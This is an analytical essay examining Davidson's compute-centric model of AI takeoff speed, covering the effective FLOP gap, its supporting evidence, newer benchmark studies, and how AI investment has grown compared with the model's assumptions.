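For this kind of work, ability rises gradually. The threshold rule can still hold if the threshold is the point where a system becomes reliable enough to use, but that point varies from task to task. A system that fails 30 percent of the time may be good enough for drafting newsletters but useless for running payroll. At the measured rate of improvement, cutting the failure rate from 30 percent to 5 percent would take about 6 to 7 years, and cutting it to 1 percent would take 11 to 14. Davidson defines "readily perform" in terms of profit and setup time and doesn't specify an error rate, so two people applying the definition to the same system could place it years apart on the curve.

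Mertens and colleagues also found that models with more than 100 billion parameters had their biggest lead over smaller ones on short tasks, while models from 2025 beat those from 2023 and 2024 by about the same amount on tasks of every length. Which tasks become easier seems to depend on how developers improved the model. That would be a problem for effective compute, because Davidson's framework treats better algorithms and more physical compute as interchangeable. The evidence is only suggestive, since the number of parameters is a poor stand-in for training compute, and newer models may differ in training budget as well as in algorithms.

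The study can't establish where the points on Davidson's curve lie. The researchers selected tasks where a language model was likely to help, which left out much of the work near the top of Moravec's landscape. They also gave the models all the information each task required, which office workers often don't get. In *How will AI automation hit*, Murray quotes Mertens warning that the success rates do not mean organisations can or should automate the same share of tasks today. Mertens and colleagues expect success rates of 88 to 97 percent by 2030 if the trend continues, and treat this as an upper bound.

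### Whether one scale fits every task

The rule also assumes that tasks have a fixed order, from those that need the least compute to those that need the most. This order need not match how difficult people find the tasks. In 2026, for example, AI proved famous open theorems while plenty of ordinary jobs still needed people.

The *Takeoff speeds report* lists several reasons why some tasks might be unusually easy for AI. The work may resemble the model's training data, there may be many human examples to learn from, or checking an answer may be much easier than finding one, as with a mathematical proof that a computer can check. Other tasks, such as driving, may be unusually hard because they require very high reliability.

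The reviewer suggested sorting tasks along two dimensions instead of one: roughly how much intelligence a person needs for the task, and how hard the task is for machines relative to people. AI would automate tasks that are easy on both dimensions first and tasks that are hard on both last. One can still combine the two dimensions into a single list of compute requirements, but the list will be longer than a scale of human intelligence alone would suggest.

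A harder problem is that developers can change the order in which tasks are automated. If a company builds thousands of practice environments for one kind of work, the compute needed to automate that work may fall sharply while the compute needed for other work, such as bookkeeping, stays the same. Davidson's model can't represent this, because it has no input for data or training environments and better algorithms lower every task's requirement by the same factor. He suggests that a fuller model might measure the gap in both compute and data, and developers could cross it with more of either. Takeoff would then be slower than the model predicts if good data takes a long time to produce, and faster if it doesn't. Data production would partly resemble the processes already in the model, since investors could pay for data and AI could help make it. But when Davidson wrote, compute was already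 doubling every one to three years, while the supply of high-quality data was not.

The variation among occupations in the MIT study fits this concern. Success rates ranged from 49.8 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. Longer tasks were significantly harder in about half of the occupational groups, but the rest showed no clear relationship between length and difficulty. A task's length may therefore be a decent guide to its difficulty only in some lines of work.

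The model's list of tasks never changes, so it can't add new tasks as they appear. In the version with bottlenecks, where slow progress on some tasks holds back overall progress, the tasks that AI can't do become more important as AI takes over the others. Davidson argues that this can stand in for new work that AI can't do at first, if we treat that work as a new use of an old skill. This is a reasonable approximation for a job like managing a team of AI agents, which draws on familiar skills.

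Weighting tasks by 2020 pay gives no value to work that no human could ever do. A reviewer expected AI to contribute such work well before it could replace people everywhere, and asked whether the model could include it. The 2020 weights also undercount tasks that machines had already made cheap by then. The reviewer gave translation as an example, and proposed repeating the analysis with pay from 2000 or 2010 to see how much the choice of year affects the results.

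### Averages and sudden jumps

The best defence of the rule is that Davidson applies it to the smallest subtasks, which are so numerous that no single one matters much. If 1,000 subtasks carry equal weight, each one that AI masters adds only a tenth of a percentage point, so the total rises smoothly even if each subtask becomes automatable all at once. Errors in some of the requirements also matter little, as long as they go in both directions.

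Automation also increases smoothly in later models. In *GATE*, the set of automatable tasks grows as compute increases and algorithms improve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts the automated share of AI research from the same two factors, using only eight parameters.

Averaging works only if the subtasks' requirements are spread out. Many subtasks may require the same ability that AI currently lacks, such as learning on the job or keeping track of a project for months. An AI that gained that ability would meet the requirements for all of them at once.

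Whole jobs could also become automatable suddenly even if the share of subtasks AI can do rises smoothly. Suppose each job consists of 20 subtasks drawn at random. When AI can do 70 percent of all subtasks, it can do every part of fewer than one job in a thousand, because 0.7²⁰ is 0.0008. At 95 percent it can fully do 36 percent of jobs, and at 99 percent, 82 percent. Most jobs would therefore become fully automatable only as the share of subtasks rises from 95 to 100 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because real jobs share many subtasks, but they show how workers could experience a crash even when automation in the model rises steadily.

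This does not cover a real jump in capabilities, in which a new method immediately achieves what would otherwise have taken years of growing compute. Because such a jump is possible, the reviewer saw a good chance that takeoff would be much faster and sooner than the model predicts. Davidson finds the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing, but gives a probability of about 6 percent to a large one near the human level, meaning more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate in a single jump.

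The simulation can't produce a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It can produce a very short takeoff when the effective FLOP gap is small, but a jump could make takeoff just as short when the gap is wide. Davidson adjusts for this by hand. His personal forecast gives a takeoff of less than a year about 10 percentage points more probability than the simulation does, mostly because of possible jumps.

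## How wide the gap is between 20 percent and full automation

The effective FLOP gap is the difference in training compute between AI that can do 20 percent of tasks and AI that can do all of them. In Moravec's picture of AI as a flood rising over a landscape of tasks, it is the rise from the water level that covers 20 percent of the land to the top of the highest peak. If full automation requires 10³⁶ FLOP, a gap of four orders of magnitude puts the 20 percent level at 10³² FLOP, and a gap of eight puts it at 10²⁸. For a given requirement, a wider gap therefore lets AI start helping with research sooner, so full automation arrives earlier even though takeoff lasts longer.

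Nobody has measured how much training compute either 20 percent or full automation requires. Davidson thinks evidence from biology and machine learning can only weakly inform estimates of the gap. His full report reviews eight lines of this evidence and weights each from 1 to 5.

### Limits from above

If existing AI falls short of 20 percent, the gap can't be wider than the distance from existing AI to AGI. When Davidson wrote, that distance was 11.5 orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to his median requirement for AGI of 10³⁶. He rounds this to 12 in the full report but gives the limit as 7.5 in the summary. The 7.5 doesn't follow from these figures, but it would if the largest run were 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. He uses that number elsewhere as a rough minimum for the 20 percent level, so he may have mixed up the two.

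That minimum comes from market data. The value AI added to the economy seemed to double about every two years, while the largest training run grew about tenfold in the same period. If the AI of 2022 could have done 1 percent of tasks, which is a generous assumption, reaching 20 percent would take just over four doublings, or about four more orders of magnitude of training compute. Davidson also judged, partly from using GPT-2 and GPT-3, that even 10²⁷ effective FLOP would not be enough for 20 percent, which limits the gap to at most nine orders of magnitude.

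These limits tighten as training runs grow. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 counts as between 5 × 10²⁶ and 10³² effective FLOP, depending on how fast algorithms have improved since 2020. If the resulting AI still can't do 20 percent of tasks, the gap is less than 9.3 orders of magnitude at the low end of that range and less than 4 at the high end. The high-end limit equals Davidson's best guess for the gap.

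### Differences between kinds of work

The gap exists because some tasks are much harder for AI than others, so the most direct evidence compares different kinds of task. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden estimated how much further OpenAI would have to scale up GPT-3 for it to do well on a range of language tests. He took published results for eight models of different sizes and grouped the tests into 11 categories, such as translation and reading comprehension. He rescaled the scores so that guessing scored zero, and extended the trends to larger models. The last test to pass 90 percent needs about four orders of magnitude more compute than the first if the trends are straight lines, and about five if they are S-shaped curves.

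Davidson made three adjustments to this result. One of the tests, completing a text, is almost the same as the task GPT-3 trained on, and leaving it out gives about four orders of magnitude. Under Chinchilla scaling, improvement takes less compute, which reduces the spread to three. He then added two orders because paid work varies much more than language tests do. Finnveden had noticed the same problem: people design tests to be suitably hard for the models of the day, so the scores end up close together. Two of the five orders in the resulting estimate therefore rest on judgement. Both sets of curves also omit the test on which GPT-3 did worst, a set of questions that people wrote specifically to fool language models.

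The compute needed also depends on the training method. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train, while GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and took 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaStar learned largely by reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and error. Davidson thinks such systems generally need several orders of magnitude more compute than language models of the same size. If some jobs need reinforcement-learning systems and others need language models, the gap should be more than four orders of magnitude. This comparison is less relevant now that developers apply reinforcement learning to language models already trained on large amounts of text. Automating office work may not require the extra compute that a game-playing network needed.

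Davidson concludes from the two comparisons that the gap is more than three orders of magnitude. His best guess is five, and he considers up to eight plausible. He gives this evidence a weight of 4.

AlphaStar's long horizon length accounts for part of its training compute, and Davidson treats horizon length as a separate line of evidence. If a one-second horizon were enough for the easier tasks and AGI needed a one-year horizon, the gap would be at least 7.5 orders of magnitude. He thinks 10 seconds and one month are more likely, which would make the gap about five orders. He gives this evidence a weight of only 2 because nobody knows whether the two systems would differ in this way.

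### Differences in skill at one kind of work

Davidson also asks how much compute it takes for AI to get from poor to excellent at a single kind of work. GPT-3's training run was about 100 times the size of GPT-2's, and he allows another factor of three for better algorithms, for a total of 2.5 orders of magnitude. After comparing what the two systems could do, he guesses that two more jumps of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language-based tasks to doing all of them, a gap of five orders of magnitude, or four under Chinchilla scaling.

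The board game Go gives a less subjective figure because players have Elo ratings, which predict how often one player beats another. An intermediate amateur is about 2,800 points below the world's best player. Each doubling of training compute added 300 to 700 points to the rating of DeepMind's Go program, so crossing that gap took four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude. Since hardly anyone pays for amateur Go, a higher starting point may be more relevant. Starting just below professional level halves the estimate to 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude.

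Davidson treats both results as underestimates, since mastering one domain should be easier than mastering all of them. He estimates a gap of at least four orders of magnitude, with a tentative best guess of five, and gives this estimate a weight of 3. He would not have reached such a high figure from Go alone, so the estimate comes mainly from his impression of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### Brains of animals and people

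The biological evidence suggests a narrower gap. A human brain does about three times as much computation as a chimpanzee's, and Davidson allows another factor of three for better "software", which puts humans roughly ten times ahead. Under Chinchilla scaling, a tenfold difference in model size means a hundredfold difference in training compute. But humans and chimpanzees spend about the same time learning, so if training compute corresponds to the computation a brain performs over that time, the difference is only tenfold.

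Comparing humans with rats gives a much wider gap. Rat brains are two orders of magnitude smaller than ours, or three with the allowance for software, which translates into 4 to 6 orders of magnitude of training compute. This measures the gap only if rats bred for the purpose could do 20 percent of human cognitive work. Davidson doesn't rule this out but prefers the chimpanzee comparison. His best guess from animals is three orders of magnitude, with a weight of 2.

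The last biological estimate uses differences between people. From a few hours with the research on brain size and IQ, Davidson concluded that a 10 percent larger brain might add about 4.5 IQ points. Multiplying a brain's size by ten takes 24 steps of 10 percent, because 1.1²⁴ is about 10. So:

24 × 4.5 points ≈ 110 points

That is the distance from an IQ of 45 to an IQ of 155, which Davidson thinks would take someone from being able to do less than 20 percent of economic tasks to nearly all of them. If a model ten times as large has the same effect and needs 100 times the training compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude. Using an IQ range of 70 to 125 halves the gap to one order of magnitude. Assuming that training compute grows only in proportion to brain size also halves it, and making both changes reduces it to half an order of magnitude.

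The summary describes this calculation as "extrapolating heroically", which is fair, since it extends a correlation observed over 10 percent differences to a tenfold difference. It also treats intelligence as a single scale. Davidson points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. To allow for this, he raises the estimate to two or three orders of magnitude and gives it a weight of 3.

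In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer accepted part of the brain argument but would halve the estimate from IQ, because Chinchilla scaling calls for ten times as much data when a model is ten times as large, while people with larger brains don't get proportionally more experience.

The reviewer saw better support for the rule in comparisons between species. Animals with more cortical neurons take longer to learn that a hidden object still exists, about two weeks in cats and eight months in humans. But humans have 65 times as many cortical neurons as cats and take only about 17 times as long. At that rate, a tenfold larger brain would get about five times as much experience, and the estimate based on chimpanzees would fall from two orders of magnitude to 1.7.

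### Why partial automation may come late

Davidson gives a weight of 4 to the remaining evidence, which has no figure attached. It concerns how hard it is to hand over only part of a job to an AI. For example, an AI might write excellent presentations from a plan in a particular format, but someone still has to produce that plan. If producing it takes more effort than the AI saves, the AI will have little effect until it can do the planning too.

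A toy example in the full report shows how this narrows the gap. The economy has 100 subtasks, and each job needs 90 of them. AI learns the subtasks one at a time in random order, and employers find it worth using on a job only when it can do at least 80 of the job's 90. When AI has learned 85 subtasks, it is useful in almost no jobs. At 90, it is useful in all of them. At 99, it can fully do a tenth of jobs, and at 100 it can fully do them all. If the 100 subtasks were spread evenly over six orders of magnitude of compute, AI would go from almost no use to full automation within the last order of magnitude.

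The result depends on the assumption that an AI must do 80 percent of a job's subtasks before employers can use it. If half were enough, AI would become useful earlier, and the gap would be three orders of magnitude instead of one. Davidson's definition of "readily perform" favours the 80 percent threshold because it gives organisations only a year to rearrange their work.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) gives some evidence that partial automation gains less from better models than full automation does. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks, alone or with one of 13 language models, and experts graded the results out of 7. On analytical tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5. When the models worked alone, their grades rose with training compute, from a little over 3 to about 6. People who had a model to help them averaged 4.3 whichever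 one they used, so those with the best models did worse work than those models did alone. Newer models still saved people time. These tasks took less than an hour, however, and people may learn to make better use of good models.

The reviewer objected to using a narrower gap to represent delays in adoption, and preferred to model the delays explicitly. A delay and a narrow gap both make takeoff shorter, but they can produce very different paths, particularly near the end, when technology is improving faster than organisations can adopt it.

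### The best guess

| Evidence | Davidson's estimate in orders of magnitude | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Training requirement | upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of current AI | upper limit of about 9 | 3 |
| Differences between kinds of work | 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Practical barriers to partial automation | narrower, no figure | 4 |
| Differences within one kind of work | 5 | 3 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
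| Horizon length | more than 5 | 2 |
| Animal brains | 3, possibly 1 | 2 |

Davidson's best guess is four orders of magnitude, and he would not be surprised by one or eight. He based this partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of this table. The five rows with a figure that isn't an upper limit average 4.2 orders. Counting the practical barriers as an estimate of two orders would lower the average to 3.7. In *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, his slides on the model, Davidson gives a median of three to four orders. He adds that effective compute in the largest runs had grown by about one order a year over the previous decade.

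Davidson doubts that the gap is smaller than two orders of magnitude, because AI's abilities grow slowly with compute. He also doubts that it is much larger than five, because IQ seems to rise quickly with brain size.

The best guess also changes with the training requirement:

| Training requirement | Best guess for the gap | Implied compute for 20 percent of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 2 to 3 orders | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP |
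| 10³⁶ FLOP | 4 orders | 10³² FLOP |
| 10³⁸ FLOP | 5 to 6 orders | 10³² to 10³³ FLOP |

The gap tends to be wider when full automation requires more training compute. If the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP, the gap must be less than three orders of magnitude, since Davidson puts the 20 percent level above 10²⁷. A requirement of 10³⁸ or more would suggest that AGI needs training with very long horizons. AI trained with shorter horizons could still do a lot of valuable work, so the gap would probably be wide. Because Davidson's simulations link the gap to the requirement, their random draws have a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude instead of four.

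### Whether to average the estimates or take the largest

The reviewer thought Davidson had combined the evidence incorrectly, because several of the figures are lower bounds. If the IQ evidence implies a gap of at least one order of magnitude and the language tests imply at least four, then the gap is at least four, and averaging the two gives an answer that is too low. The reviewer would use roughly the largest figure instead.

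The gap could be very large. The language tests suggest a spread of at least four orders of magnitude among language tasks, and AlphaStar suggests at least another four for work that needs reinforcement learning. If these spreads add together, the easiest language task and the hardest reinforcement-learning task are more than eight orders of magnitude apart, provided that people are paid to do both.

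The reviewer also rejected most of the evidence from within a single domain. AI had already gone from beginner to superhuman in some fields while hardly starting on others, so the range of skill within one field is weak evidence of the distance between fields. That range could also overstate the gap, because it includes skill levels nobody pays for, such as amateur Go. The reviewer did accept IQ as a possibly very loose lower bound, since people with a wide range of IQs earn a living and more demanding jobs tend to require higher ones.

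The objection's reasoning about lower bounds is sound, and Davidson concedes that the figures from Go, IQ and animals leave out AI's uneven strengths. He raises them to compensate, but his brain-based figures are still about two orders of magnitude below those based on differences between kinds of work. Without the brain and single-domain evidence, the remaining estimates, from horizon length and differences between kinds of work, are both about five orders of magnitude. The objection therefore adds about one order to the best guess.

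The argument for eight is weaker. The figures are rough guesses, and taking the largest of them tends to select the one with the largest error. If five estimates of the same quantity each had a typical error of two orders of magnitude, the largest would be too high by 2.3 orders of magnitude on average. AlphaStar's extra compute also comes partly from its long horizon, and nobody has shown that the hardest language tasks are the ones that need additional compute-intensive reinforcement learning.

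The reviewer also measured the gap from the easiest task with any economic value, while Davidson measures it from the point where AI can already do 20 percent of the work. In the model's code, the distance from the first task to the last is 1.5 times Davidson's gap, so a spread of eight orders of magnitude between the easiest and hardest tasks implies a gap of 5.3, and a spread of five implies 3.3. If tasks were spread evenly instead, the gap would be four-fifths of the full distance, or 6.4 and 4 orders of magnitude. This correction roughly cancels the extra order of magnitude from dropping the weaker evidence. The practical barriers then lower the estimate again, but a rule that takes the largest lower bound can't account for them. Four orders of magnitude is still defensible as a central guess despite the objection, but six becomes easier to defend than one.

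### How unevenly capabilities have arrived since 2023

Davidson had to infer the spread between tasks from language tests and a video game. Researchers have since compared AI's progress across many more kinds of work. They usually report time lags or differences in performance, which can be converted to effective compute at the earlier rate of one order of magnitude a year. If algorithms now improve as fast as Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year, effective compute grows by more than 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, and the gaps below are proportionally wider.

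METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses existing benchmarks to compare AI time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI has a 50 percent chance of completing. In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but doubling about as fast. METR put computer use about two years behind, which is about two orders of magnitude of effective compute.

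Self-driving looked much worse, with Tesla's system improving by one doubling every 20 months. A skill that started 100 times behind and improved that slowly would need 11 years to reach where the others are now. Those 11 years shouldn't be converted into 11 orders of magnitude of training compute, because a driving system has to run on a computer in the car and doesn't grow in step with the largest training runs. But full automation still depends on the slowest skills, and METR had little data on those. Its benchmarks barely cover management or nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks for skills that are about to improve. Finnveden's language tests were also biased towards a narrow spread between skills.

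METR (2026) again reports that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. On its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new measurements, METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. These are orders of magnitude in task length, so they don't translate directly into the gap. If horizons double every four months, they grow by 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, and a tenfold increase in task length requires about one order of magnitude more compute. If they double every seven months, the same increase requires about two. A spread of three orders of magnitude in task length would then correspond to three to six orders of magnitude of compute.

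Mertens and colleagues evaluated AI on ordinary work and found a smaller spread, with 19 percentage points between the occupational groups with the lowest and highest success rates. The best models were improving by 8 to 10 points a year, so the whole range amounts to about two years of progress, or two orders of magnitude. Newer models improved by similar amounts in most groups. But the study covered only self-contained tasks that suited language models, with answers limited to 700 words, and the work it left out is probably harder for AI.

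Reliability could widen the gap even if every kind of work were equally easy for AI. If the easiest work to automate can tolerate a failure rate of 30 percent and the hardest only 5 percent, AI would take six or seven years to get from one to the other at that study's pace. That amounts to a gap of six or seven orders of magnitude from reliability alone. But AGI only has to match human professionals, who also make mistakes. If a manager would send back one in ten pieces of human work, AI only has to reach a 10 percent failure rate. Getting there from 30 percent would take 3.5 to 4.4 years, so the gap would be about four orders of magnitude.

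Merali's experiment measures the effect of training compute more directly. On analytical tasks, a tenfold increase in training compute raised the grade of a model working alone by 0.51 points. At that rate, going from the human average of 3.5 to a grade of 6 takes about five orders of magnitude, close to Davidson's guess for a single kind of work. The newer models also had better algorithms, so the same gain probably took a larger increase in effective compute. A grade of 6 is also well above the professionals' average, and AI could replace many people before reaching it.

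Merali also found slower progress on "agentic" tasks, which require several steps with outside tools, such as building a project schedule in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Each year of model progress cut the time people needed by 10.7 percent on analytical tasks and by 4.8 percent on agentic ones. At those rates, the same improvement takes 2.3 times as long on agentic tasks. But the agentic figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the participants had only a text chatbot with few tools, so the difference may be due more to the software than to the models.

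The new evidence raises the low end of the estimate more than it lowers the high end. Even among digital tasks that suit language models, the slower kinds of work are about two orders of magnitude behind the faster ones, and most of the work not yet measured is likely to be harder. The gap could now be as small as one order only if practical barriers keep AI out of most jobs until it can do almost all of them. Davidson's central guess of four still fits the data, but six or seven are also possible because the studies have measured so little of the work that AI will probably learn last.

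## How spending rises once AI shows its value

How quickly effective compute crosses the gap depends partly on how much people invest in AI. In the Full Takeoff Model, they invest much more once they see how valuable AI is.

When Davidson wrote, the world was investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, while he thought systems well short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to world output. He expected governments, militaries and the heads of large technology companies to notice the mismatch by the time AI was producing that much value, and probably earlier because of impressive demonstrations. In the model, this wake-up comes when AI can readily automate 6 percent of tasks, which is worth about $3 trillion a year at $500 billion for each percent. Spending therefore starts growing faster before takeoff, which begins at 20 percent.

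### The assumed rates

The model splits the money behind the largest training run into two factors:

spending on the largest run = world spending on AI chips × share of those chips used in the run

After wake-up, the share triples every year until it reaches about 10 percent, which a developer could achieve by using 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. Davidson estimated that the share grew faster between 2012 and 2018, by a factor of ten every 18 months, but he expected that making so many chips work together would get harder. He describes the growth after wake-up as threefold a year but gives a continuous rate of 72 percent, which only doubles the share each year; tripling it would take 110 percent.

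World spending on chips doubles about every three years, a continuous rate of 22 percent. Davidson assumed that after wake-up, growth in spending would be limited by how fast manufacturers could expand, since buyers would pay for almost any chips they could get. He therefore looked at industries facing very strong demand. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had grown at continuous rates of 14 to 29 percent a year, and munitions production in the Second World War had grown at 20 to 45 percent. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, and if the number of factories doubled in that time, it would grow at 14 to 35 percent a year. These comparisons are loose, and he called his estimates wild guesses.

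Growth in spending on software research changes least, rising from a continuous rate of 20 percent a year before wake-up to 25 percent after. Given Davidson's estimate of the returns to research, algorithmic efficiency then grows at a continuous rate of 31 percent a year, or 1.36-fold. FLOP per dollar doubles every three years at first, and its growth gradually speeds up.

Spending also grows for longer in Davidson's model than in Bio Anchors. Cotra assumed that growth would nearly stop once a single training run cost about $200 billion, while Davidson lets it continue until spending reaches about 1 percent of world output, or $1 trillion when he wrote.

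### Crossing the gap without AI's help

From these rates, one can work out by hand how long takeoff would last if AI never helped with research or the economy. Davidson puts the growth of effective compute at about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the share of chips is rising, and 0.4 once it has stopped. If there is room for the share to rise tenfold, it supplies one of the four orders in his best-guess gap, and everything else has to supply three:

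3 orders ÷ 0.4 orders a year = 7.5 years

He rounds this to eight. The tenfold rise in the share adds no time because it happens while the other factors grow.

If the gap is two orders of magnitude, the other factors have to supply only one, which takes 2.5 years. The share takes two to three years to rise tenfold, depending on which of Davidson's two rates applies, so takeoff lasts two to three years. Halving the gap cuts the time by about two-thirds.

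A company or government could cross a small enough gap just by spending more. It could buy most of Nvidia's or TSMC's output for a year and, using existing chips and algorithms, train a system with a hundred times as much compute as any before it. In 2022, Davidson thought the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run could grow by three to four orders of magnitude. He expected this room for growth to shrink to one or two by 2030, because spending on the largest runs would grow faster than the supply of chips. Scaling up early therefore makes a sudden jump later less likely, although it could also bring forward "wake-up", the point when AI shows its value and spending rises.

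The full simulation gives slower progress than the hand calculation. With AI's contribution to research and the economy switched off, Davidson gets about 12 years for the same gap of four orders of magnitude, an average of 0.33 orders of magnitude a year. Progress is slower because the simulation distinguishes the chips made each year from the total stock, which takes time to respond when production speeds up. New chip designs also take time to reach the factory, and doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work.

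Twelve years is slightly longer than the 11 that Cotra's early trends would give, but shorter than the 15 to 16 at her later rate. In this version, wake-up therefore mainly stops spending from levelling off. The much shorter takeoffs that Davidson reports depend on AI doing part of the work.

### What happened to the growth rates

A 2025 re-run of the model with newer data found that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, with physical compute in the largest runs growing four- to fivefold and algorithms becoming three times as efficient. The original interactive version started at only 2.5-fold a year. Davidson could have started from the previous decade's growth rate of tenfold a year. Half of that growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from higher spending, according to his slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*. The model started much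 slower partly because he made a cautious assumption about algorithms.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated in November, training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. This implies that spending on chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.49).

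| Yearly growth | Assumed just after wake-up | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| World spending on AI chips | 1.25-fold | about 1.7-fold |
| Share of the world's chips in the largest run | 2- to 3-fold | about 1.7- to 1.9-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.26-fold | 1.49-fold |
| Physical compute in the largest run | 3- to 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.36-fold | 3-fold in the re-run, 10-fold in Epoch AI's best guess |
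| Effective compute in the largest run | about 5-fold | 12- to 50-fold |

At the observed rates, effective compute would grow by four orders of magnitude in 2.4 to 3.7 years, even with no further acceleration. Most of the difference from Davidson's figures comes from estimates of algorithmic progress, where the evidence is weakest. Across Epoch AI's full range for algorithmic progress, effective compute could be growing 10-fold to 250-fold a year.

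Physical compute has grown about as fast as Davidson expected just after wake-up, but the supply of chips grew faster than he assumed and the share going to the largest run grew more slowly. He had said he would be surprised if world spending on chips grew at a continuous rate above 40 percent, and the recent growth of 1.7-fold a year is a continuous rate of 52 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because he was thinking of how fast the world could build new capacity, and some of the recent growth probably came from making AI chips in place of other kinds.

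The share still has a lot of room to grow. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so running them all at full speed for a year would give roughly 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI, which is less than 0.1 percent of that. Raising the share to Davidson's limit of 10 percent would add two orders of magnitude, rather than the one allowed in the hand calculation, and would shorten that calculation's eight years to five. However, Grok 4 dates from 2025, and developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

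Using that room would take chips away from other work. OpenAI had only 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and it needed that for research, training and serving users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. If two companies started with 20 percent and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's merely tripled, they would have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. Continuing to quadruple would require spending on AI infrastructure to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

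Growth from longer training runs may end sooner. Epoch AI finds that the largest runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. Runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. They could compensate by using more chips at once, but the share would then reach its limit sooner. Davidson's pattern of fast growth followed by slower growth may therefore be right even though his rates were too low.

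### Whether wake-up has already happened

Judged by spending, AI has already shown its value. Epoch AI puts investment in AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of nearly $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

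Spending began to rise when automation was far below 6 percent. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, when Davidson put AI at below 1 percent of tasks. The central guess in the 2025 re-run was that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and research is supposed to be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The re-run still placed wake-up in the future, between 2025 and 2028. Investors seem to have acted on what they expected AI to do, years before it could do work worth $3 trillion.

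The pattern of growth doesn't match the model either. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and then slowed to 2.5-fold a year, whereas growth in the model switches from one steady rate to a higher one. Training compute in the largest runs has followed roughly the same trend since 2020, with no obvious change in 2023.

The real wake-up may still be to come, and governments may one day spend on AI as they spend on wars, but spending has less room to grow than it did. Another tenfold increase would take AI investment to nearly 10 percent of world output, which is about where Davidson caps world spending on compute.

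An early wake-up tends to bring full automation sooner but lengthen takeoff, because developers use up the easy growth before AI can perform 20 percent of tasks. If the share of chips has already hit its limit by then, the hand calculation for a gap of four orders of magnitude gives a takeoff of ten years instead of eight.

### Spending that can only rise

Davidson calls his treatment of investment "hacky". Spending in the model depends on the automatable share of tasks, not on whether a larger training run would pay for itself. Once that share passes 6 percent, only the model's caps on spending slow it down. He has acknowledged that this could go wrong if AI companies capture so little of the value they create that they can never raise the money for runs costing much more than about $5 billion, even after wake-up.

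The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle is growing by about 70 percent a year, while their cash from operations is growing by 23 percent. On those trends, spending would exceed cash from operations around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had already fallen from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, according to The Next Web (2026). The more these companies rely on outside investors, the more their spending depends on how much those investors expect AI to earn.

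Those investors became more doubtful in the autumn. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links a $1 trillion fall in the value of the Nasdaq 100 to fears about AI spending. If wake-up could not be reversed, neither the doubts nor the fall would affect how much companies spend.

Forecasts of five companies' AI capital spending in 2026 rose from $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, and by the end of October the companies were on course to spend up to $828 billion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a mid-October forecast that nine companies, including four Chinese ones, will increase their spending by more than half in 2027. The companies won't report their spending for the last quarter of 2026 until early 2027.

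Spending could keep rising even if the market falls. The five companies are still profitable, and most hold large cash reserves. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity that will open in 2027 and 2028 is probably already under construction. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), an August case study of Anthropic, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to compute growth at the leading developers.

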